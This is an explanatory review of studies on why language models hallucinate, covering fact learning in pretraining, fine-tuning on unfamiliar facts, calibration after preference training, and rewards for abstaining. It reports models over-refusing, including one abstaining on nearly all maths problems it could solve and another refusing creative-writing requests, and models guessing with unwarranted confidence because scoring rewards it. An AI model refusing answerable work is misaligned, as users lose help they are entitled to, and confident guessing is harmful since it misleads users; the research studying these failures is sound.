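In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2023 bound on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, which gives most facts few copies and a handful very many. They could change the shape of the distribution to raise or lower the share of facts that appeared only once.

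Researchers first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be lower than the share of once-seen facts because its lower bound is that share minus miscalibration, which also rose.

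Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small pretrained models on invented biographies. In one test, which used T5-Small, 28% of the facts appeared once. The researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training to make the model miscalibrated. It then made about 40% fewer false statements when it wrote biographies freely. Its miscalibration rose and stayed high. Its accuracy in completing a given person's details stayed roughly level, whereas under ordinary training it would have kept improving slowly.

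A model can lower its error rate in free writing just by writing more often about the people it has seen repeatedly. Accuracy stayed level when the person was specified, which suggests that this may be much of what happened. Such a change wouldn't help a user who asks about someone else. Miao and Kearns themselves warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

The timing of the repetition also matters. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current assistants, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. All of these models were already pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show what repetition would do during pretraining.

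Miao and Kearns think their results challenge the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. However, developers can remove copied documents and still keep separate ones that state the same fact in different words.

### How recall develops during pretraining

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how a model comes to know a fact, which the bounds don't describe. They trained a model with 44 million weights from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the researchers tested recall with sentences about that person that were not in the training data.

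The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, it began to link individual people to their attributes. During the flat period, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point in the text where it must predict an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the flat period disappeared.

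The model began making confident errors about unseen people at the same time as it learned facts about seen ones. It put too much probability on particular wrong birthplaces, whereas an ideal model would respond to an unfamiliar name with the general statistics from the first phase, spreading its probability over many birthplaces. Training in practice can therefore add overconfidence to the errors that the bounds predict. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about seen ones, and this difference could help it decide when to abstain.

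The frequency of names also affects answers early in the training of real models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied this in OLMo 2 1B. The model's first public checkpoint had already seen about 3 billion tokens, so the researchers retrained it from scratch and tested it every 200 steps up to that point with comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. In these early checkpoints, how often each name occurs in text influenced the answers most.

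Training can lower a model's loss without improving its factual recall. In an extreme case from *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a pretrained Llama model with a billion weights was trained for 100 passes over the same documents. Its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The models in that study learned little about rarely mentioned entities and soon lost what they did learn.

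### Knowledge a model has but doesn't use

To test whether models hallucinate only about facts they haven't learned, researchers need to know what was in the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 2's training text for the names of people, things and concepts. They then gave the Instruct models four-option questions about frequent names, names that occur exactly once, and events after the models' release. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

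| Model | Frequent names | Names seen once | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 | 54 | 33–34 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88 | 61 | 36–38 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 92 | 68 | 44 |

The models evidently learned something from single mentions, and larger models learned more. But the models also scored above chance on later events, which they could not have read about, so some of the correct answers about once-seen names must be good guesses. The scores for later events would probably be higher if the researchers had not removed every question that any of the models could answer without options. The search matched only exact names, so it could have missed a second mention under another name.

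Ye and colleagues argue that the models store rare facts but often fail to express them. For names seen only once, a simple classifier using the 7B model's activations scored 84% at distinguishing the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because activations can indicate that an answer is wrong without containing the right one.

The models often failed to detect when they lacked the knowledge to answer. The 32B model's assessments of its own answers were accurate 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training data, but only 53% to 55% of the time on later events, where guessing would give 50%.

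*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) provides better evidence of unused knowledge. The study followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, testing each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact was not available by the expected checkpoint. This figure depends on what counts as retrieval. For a 32B model, a stricter threshold lowered it from 50.3% to 33.5%.

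Elhelo and colleagues also found small sets of neurons and attention heads in OLMo 2 7B that mattered for one fact in one format. For official languages, switching off one of these sets cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed the other results by 8% at most. When the model reasoned step by step, it recovered most of the lost accuracy, apparently by drawing on what it had learned through other formats. A wrong answer to a direct question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

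A model may also recognise a fact before it can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could reliably check a statement before they could answer the matching question. This gap was not visible in the training loss. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither check nor produce answers for the least documented items, could only check them for better documented ones, and could do both for the best documented. Davidson and colleagues inferred how much text covers each topic and year, since the training data of these models are not public.

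A model may fail to apply a relevant fact even when it can produce that fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

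Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequency in the training text. Text about special relativity almost always mentions Einstein, so a model may pick him over Fermi even when the description says that the physicist did *not* formulate the theory. Their mathematical argument assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, so it shows what happens when a model ignores the deciding clue but doesn't explain why it would ignore it. They also tested only finished assistants, so it is unclear how much of this failure comes from pretraining rather than later stages.

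## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up?

People or other models write the example answers for SFT, so the answers often contain facts the base model never learned. Many researchers have suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it has no grounds for. This could mean that fine-tuning makes a model wrong about facts it used to get right, or that it determines how the model responds to questions it can't answer. There is good evidence for both effects, but they seem to have different causes.

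### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the founding experiment on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They used short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. Each time, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. This gave four categories of facts:

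- For *highly known* facts (24%), the top answer was always right.
- For *maybe known* facts (23%), the top answer was right with some sets of samples but not others.
- For *weakly known* facts (17%), the top answer was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- For *unknown* facts (36%), all 170 answers were wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. They tested it on facts that were not in the training data. The model always gave an answer, so lower accuracy meant more false answers.

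The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and deleting them barely changed the result. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything and the harm was clear. With a dataset that was half unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

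$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the size of the dataset, and the other two numbers are how many known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples in a dataset are unknown, learning all of them therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

The model had known some of the lost facts very well. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without grounds, but the same results could arise if new facts interfered with old ones.

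### Habit or interference?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and then tested these two explanations. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data rose to 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Training only on known facts caused no such drop.

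To find the cause, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the identifiers by 4 at most. If SFT were teaching a general habit of answering without grounds, both should have done similar harm, because the model had no grounds for either kind of answer. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell more when the invented names were more similar to real cities in the base model's activations. The loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixed kinds, and 10.3 for the most realistic names.

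Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each name has an internal vector k, and each possible answer y has a vector u_y. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new name j with the answer a. The score of answer y for an old name h then changes by:

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first product measures how strongly the step promotes answer y, and the second measures how much the two names overlap. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan also moves towards Greece. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece hardly affects the answer for Milan, because the two names overlap little.

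This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the loss of known facts. It doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess about random identifiers without guessing about ordinary names. The test also covered only facts the model already knew, whereas a habit of guessing should matter most on questions it can't answer.

If interference is the cause, developers can reduce the damage without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then penalised the model in later training for moving away from that copy's predictions. This cut the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

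The damage from ordinary instruction data may be much smaller. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, its accuracy on known facts was only 2.6 points below the base model's. When they added the penalty, its accuracy was 3.1 points above the base model's.

The harm also depends on how the new facts are distributed. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies that gave each person's birth year, death year, major and university. They taught the model some of these biographies before fine-tuning and left the rest new. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. The same number of new facts did much less harm if the data also included known examples of that attribute.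 These results came after only three passes over the fine-tuning data, so a short training run may not protect a model when a whole type of fact is new to it.

After training on new facts, the model also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. A small amount of known data near the end of training restored this attention and much of the lost accuracy. Dang and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 1.5B but repeated key experiments on other models, including one with 32 billion weights.

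### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Unfamiliar training examples can also change how a model answers questions that it never knew the answer to. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that the model learns a single blind guess for examples it can't work out:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

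Here U is the set of unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target answer for example i, and L is the training loss. The guess does not depend on the question, so in SFT the best guess matches the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

An experiment on Llama 2 7B tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the familiar examples had A, B, C and D as answers equally often, but the unfamiliar ones had only B or C. The more unfamiliar a test question was, the closer the model came to splitting its answers evenly between B and C.

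In another test, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then gave this reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples instead, familiarity did not affect how often the model abstained. The effect therefore depends on pairing "I don't know" with facts the model lacks, not on how often the phrase appears in training.

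*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on realistic data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on conversations written by volunteers. They split each response into single claims and counted a claim as known if the base model could recall it fairly consistently when asked in different ways. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known. The researchers then made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which claims the answers kept. The table shows the results when the models wrote 500 short biographies.

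| Known share of the knowledge claims in training | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first refused 16 times as often as the second. The blind-guess explanation fits this well. In the first training set, refusals were the only responses to prompts that required unknown facts, so refusing could become the default response to questions about unfamiliar people. The other two sets also contained confident answers with unknown facts.

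The known-only model made fewer false claims, but it also made 37% fewer supported claims than the model trained on an even mix, so much of the improvement comes from the model answering less often. A closely related model refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Training on 50% known claims gave almost the same results as training on 0%, so the effect was not proportional to the share of unknown facts, unlike in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

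### How models recognise familiar names

To abstain only on unfamiliar questions, a model needs an internal signal of what is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a signal in the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got none right. Some features were active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

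These features came from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat model. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly every time, and removing that feature from its weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

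The unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name. Dang and colleagues saw a similar change after training on new facts, but neither team tested whether that training acts through this feature.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group, so the model answers "basketball" when the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model responds with an apology. Without the conversation format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

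The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact isn't. For example, Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Most of these interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests the mechanism is only part of the explanation.

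Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model to refuse when it doesn't recognise a name, while the ability to recognise names comes from pretraining. The model probably needs suitable training examples to learn this. Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2, whereas Becker and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B refused only 4 of 500 biography requests after SFT on the original conversations.

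It is less certain that the "can't answer" features themselves are new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that a method for comparing the features of base and chat models can label a concept as new when the base model already represents it in another way.

*H-Neurons* (2025) gives further evidence that the internal signs of hallucination exist before SFT. Classifiers that used a small set of neurons to predict false answers in finished assistants also worked on the corresponding base models, and fine-tuning had barely changed those neurons' weights. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict false answers and affect accuracy. But it found no neurons that did this across all three of its question sets, so these neurons are probably a sample from a larger pattern rather than a dedicated source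 of hallucination.

### Falsehoods reinforced during training

Becker and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar facts in SFT by training a model on its own answers. This did not reduce false claims, probably because the base model's answers contained falsehoods too. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found a related problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model says in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then retracts this and reaches the right final answer. The reward depends on the final answer, so training makes the whole response more probable, including the false statement.

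The researchers trained six Qwen and OLMo models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. They started from released assistants for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For QuALITY, a set of questions about particular stories and articles, they trained base models on those texts and then applied supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from the reasoning in correct responses and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood and three alternatives as options. The researchers then tested whether checkpoints chose the falsehood more often after the model had produced it in training:

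$$m(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j(h) - a_{\text{before}}(h)$$

C is the set of later checkpoints, and a_j(h) is 1 if checkpoint j chooses the falsehood h and 0 otherwise. The final term is the same measure for the last checkpoint before the model produced the falsehood.

On average, the rate rose by 4.83 percentage points. It rose by only 0.17 points for falsehoods that the models produced on held-out questions, which received no reward. The effect appeared in all six models and on both datasets. Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference, with an average gap of 0.08 points between retracted and unretracted falsehoods.

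The increase was generally larger for harder questions, probably because a rare correct response gets a larger advantage. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, a correct response has an advantage of 0.875 before any rescaling when it is the only correct one out of eight, compared with 0.125 when seven of the eight are correct.

The models also became less likely to reject the falsehoods. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after producing the falsehood. The models generally retained these falsehoods through a second pass over the data. A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the effect on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

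An increase of about 5 points is small for any one falsehood, but between 27% and 55% of the sentences in sampled reasoning contained a false claim. The multiple-choice test doesn't show how often a model would state these falsehoods unprompted, although their probability as free text also rose. The true answer was an option in only 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions that the researchers checked, so a model that chose a falsehood usually wasn't rejecting the truth. After one pass of training, the models chose the truth on 15 of those 39 questions, down from 27, and the falsehood on 14, up from 8.

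The same training improved accuracy on held-out questions, by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA over two passes. A model can become more accurate overall while growing more confident in some of its own errors. SFT on written-out reasoning might have a similar effect, since it also makes retracted statements more probable, but Atmakuru and Goyal tracked falsehoods only during reinforcement learning.

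### Does SFT create hallucination?

Base models already guess when they lack a fact needed to complete a sentence, as we would expect from the statistical bounds on pretraining. The basic tendency to make things up therefore doesn't come from SFT. But SFT can cause new errors by damaging knowledge the model already had, especially during long training on many unfamiliar facts that resemble familiar ones.

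SFT also changes when a model gives a hallucinated answer rather than abstaining, and in ordinary instruction data this is probably the larger effect. The loss of known facts on Alpaca was small, but refusals changed greatly when Becker and colleagues altered which claims the training answers contained. These results come from different models and tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, they suggest that the common belief is partly right, because unfamiliar facts in SFT can teach a model to answer where it would otherwise have learned to abstain.

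## What do preference training and reinforcement learning do to guessing and confidence?

The stages after SFT can change how often a model is wrong, how confident it is when wrong, and how willing it is to abstain. A stage can improve one of these and worsen another.

Suppose two answers to a kind of question, A and B, are right 60% and 40% of the time, and a model gives them with those same probabilities. It is well calibrated, and it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Now suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If q is the probability of answering A, the expected reward is:

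$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

The expected reward is highest when q, the probability that the model answers A, is 1. The trained model therefore always answers A, which lowers its error rate from 48% to 40%. But it now gives A a probability of 100% although A is right only 60% of the time, and it still never says "I don't know". Training the model to imitate text in which A appears 60% of the time and B 40% doesn't cause this overconfidence, because the loss, −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), is lowest when q is 0.6.

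### Confident errors at each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied errors that a model makes with high confidence. They counted an answer as a confident hallucination if it was wrong and the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95:

$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)^{1/T} \ge 0.95$$

Here x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. The researchers used 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, two public datasets. Across five model families with 7 to 14 billion weights, the base models gave confident wrong answers to 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions, and the released assistants to 2.5% to 9.3%. The chat format explains part of this increase. Mistral 7B Instruct made 1,630 confident errors with its chat template and 864 with a plain question-and-answer prompt, but its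 base model made 63.

The researchers also followed Tülu 3 8B through its training stages. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.28 | 6.49 | 4.1 |
| After SFT | 1.16 | 13.25 | 8.1 |
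| After DPO | 2.79 | 21.29 | 11.6 |
| After RLVR | 3.83 | 24.62 | 13.5 |

Confident errors rose at every stage, with the largest increase from DPO (1.63 points). But confident correct answers rose too, so the model became more confident in general.

### Could sharper probabilities explain this?

Post-training might only have sharpened the model's probabilities, which means raising each one to a power above 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1. With a power of 2.5, a split of 80% to 20% between two answers becomes 97% to 3%. The top answer then passes the 0.95 threshold, although the model ranks the same answer first as before and has learned nothing. The share of answers above the threshold that are wrong would also rise, because the base model was less sure of the answers that newly pass.

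A little sharpening could add many confident errors. The Mistral 7B base model made 186 errors at a threshold of 0.95 but 1,341 at a threshold of 0.80, so most of the 1,341 were between the two thresholds. The 0.95 threshold is also less strict than it looks, because Tülu 3's answers are about three tokens long, and three tokens at 0.95 give the whole answer a probability of only 0.86. Even a well-calibrated model could therefore be wrong on up to 14% of the answers that barely meet the threshold.

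Older evidence also suggests that sharpening matters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. That temperature undoes sharpening in which each probability was raised to the power of 2.5 and the results were rescaled to sum to one. The paper also says that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that a temperature change can't repair.

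If sharpening were the only change, the model's most probable answers would stay the same, and so would its accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training in one comparison but improved on both datasets in another. Some answers changed in both comparisons, so sharpening probably isn't the whole explanation, though differences in prompts may account for some of the changes.

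After post-training, the probabilities still partly separated right answers from wrong ones among answers above the threshold, with a score of 0.66 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, where guessing would score 0.5. The separation was of limited practical use, since discarding the least confident fifth of these answers raised Mistral's accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

To measure how much of the increase is sharpening, someone could fit a separate temperature to each Tülu 3 checkpoint and count the confident errors again. Until then, the figures are good evidence that each stage made the model more confident, but weaker evidence that each stage made its confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

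Huang and colleagues attribute the increase in confident errors under DPO to its loss, which keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows, so training keeps widening the gap. In their experiments, one pass over 3,000 preference pairs raised the confident errors of Mistral 7B Instruct only from 1,615 to 1,630, but eight passes raised them to 2,409 and lowered the model's accuracy. When the researchers capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, only 56 fewer than before training.

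### Does SFT or preference training harm calibration more?

Other researchers have measured calibration more broadly, usually with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruct versions. The instruct versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their calibration error was 13.1 points higher. Using the chat template added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

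It is less clear which stage is responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer even if they were worded differently. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was much worse. This fits the example with answers A and B, since the loss in pretraining and SFT favours accurate probabilities and the DPO loss doesn't. However, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the harm to calibration and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect.

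Both results are plausible because SFT favours probabilities that match its training data, which may not match the questions users ask. If the example answers are always confident, or the model sees them many times, SFT can make it overconfident too. The 2023 work found more damage from longer fine-tuning and from synthetic data with an unrepresentative mix of examples. Later stages are also likely to add less overconfidence if the model is already overconfident after SFT.

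*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B using the same data, and found that calibration was good after SFT but worse after the other two. This is better controlled than a comparison of released models. But for trivia and mathematics, the rejected response in every DPO pair was an empty string. These pairs train a model to prefer any answer to none, so the DPO result may not apply to ordinary preference data.

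Reinforcement learning can also make a model's confidence more useful for some purposes. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence in its finished reasoning was a good guide to which of several attempts to trust. A model can therefore be overconfident on average and still rank its answers well by confidence.

Most users never see token probabilities, only the wording of an answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that finished assistants used a hedge, such as "I think" or "probably", in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong, so a user could not assume that an unhedged answer was right.

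### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, whose bounds explain why base models make errors, also propose a reason why later training doesn't remove them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know earns 1/365 of a point on average by picking a random date, and nothing by abstaining.

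Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If it is only 70% sure, it should abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. With t = 0, wrong answers lose no points, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

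Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state how confident a model should be before answering. Developers could then use one model for every confidence threshold, as long as it adjusts how often it answers. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, a cautious model would score higher on some tests and one that guesses more would score higher on others.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer containing falsehoods. The paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucination would therefore not help much if the main tests still reward guessing.

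The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it only shows which behaviour gets the best score. Benchmark scores influence a model indirectly, when developers use them to choose between training recipes or checkpoints, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong that influence is. The argument applies more directly to RLVR, where the same scoring rule is often the training reward.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

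Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one of the three test sets, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave this reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The rate dropped for all four models on all three sets.

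*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in Tülu 3. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises and ones about events after a model's training. Abstention mostly improved through SFT and DPO, then got worse after RLVR. The main exception was questions with missing context, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unknown weight, for which abstention had already dropped sharply at SFT.

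In Tülu 3, DPO increased confident errors on factual questions but mostly made the model more likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. RLVR made the model worse on both kinds of question. The two kinds differ because a model may recognize that a problem is missing a number without recognizing that it doesn't know a fact.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the assistants they were trained from. Both had learned to reason by imitating a teacher model's reasoning, so SFT on such reasoning can reduce abstention without reinforcement learning. Letting them reason for more tokens generally made abstention worse, though it improved their accuracy.

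The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concluded that reasoning models can often detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to act on it. This suggests that training for right answers reduces a model's tendency to abstain more than its ability to recognise an unanswerable question.

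### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the reward causes models to guess, changing the reward should help. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering these with "I don't know". Qwen2.5 7B then abstained on 81% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It also abstained on 94% of unanswerable factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical.

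Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder set. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%. Faulty data may explain some of these drops, since a manual check found that about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems were not valid.

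The 94% result is also hard to interpret because every answerable question in the tests was mathematical, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have done even better.

Another approach is to penalise wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A reward that treated abstentions and wrong answers alike quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward kept it at a meaningful level. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is fixed. It is the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining from question to question, from 1 if all the model's attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed.

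A fixed three-way reward can also train a model to abstain too early. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question, seven wrong and one an abstention. The mean reward is −0.875, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.875, and training makes abstaining more likely. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they get the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have learned to solve it. *KARL* (2026) found that models could fall into this state early in training and not recover.

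Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give the clearest example of training that makes a model abstain too often, in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on school mathematics problems, and it solved 70.1% of those it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points. The model kept answering when the penalty was smaller, but at four times the break-even penalty it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including ones it had always solved before.

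A penalty of about 9.4 points should make a model abstain when it is less than 90% sure but still answer problems it always gets right. Instead, the model learned to abstain on almost every problem. One likely reason is that training on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others, so abstaining on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

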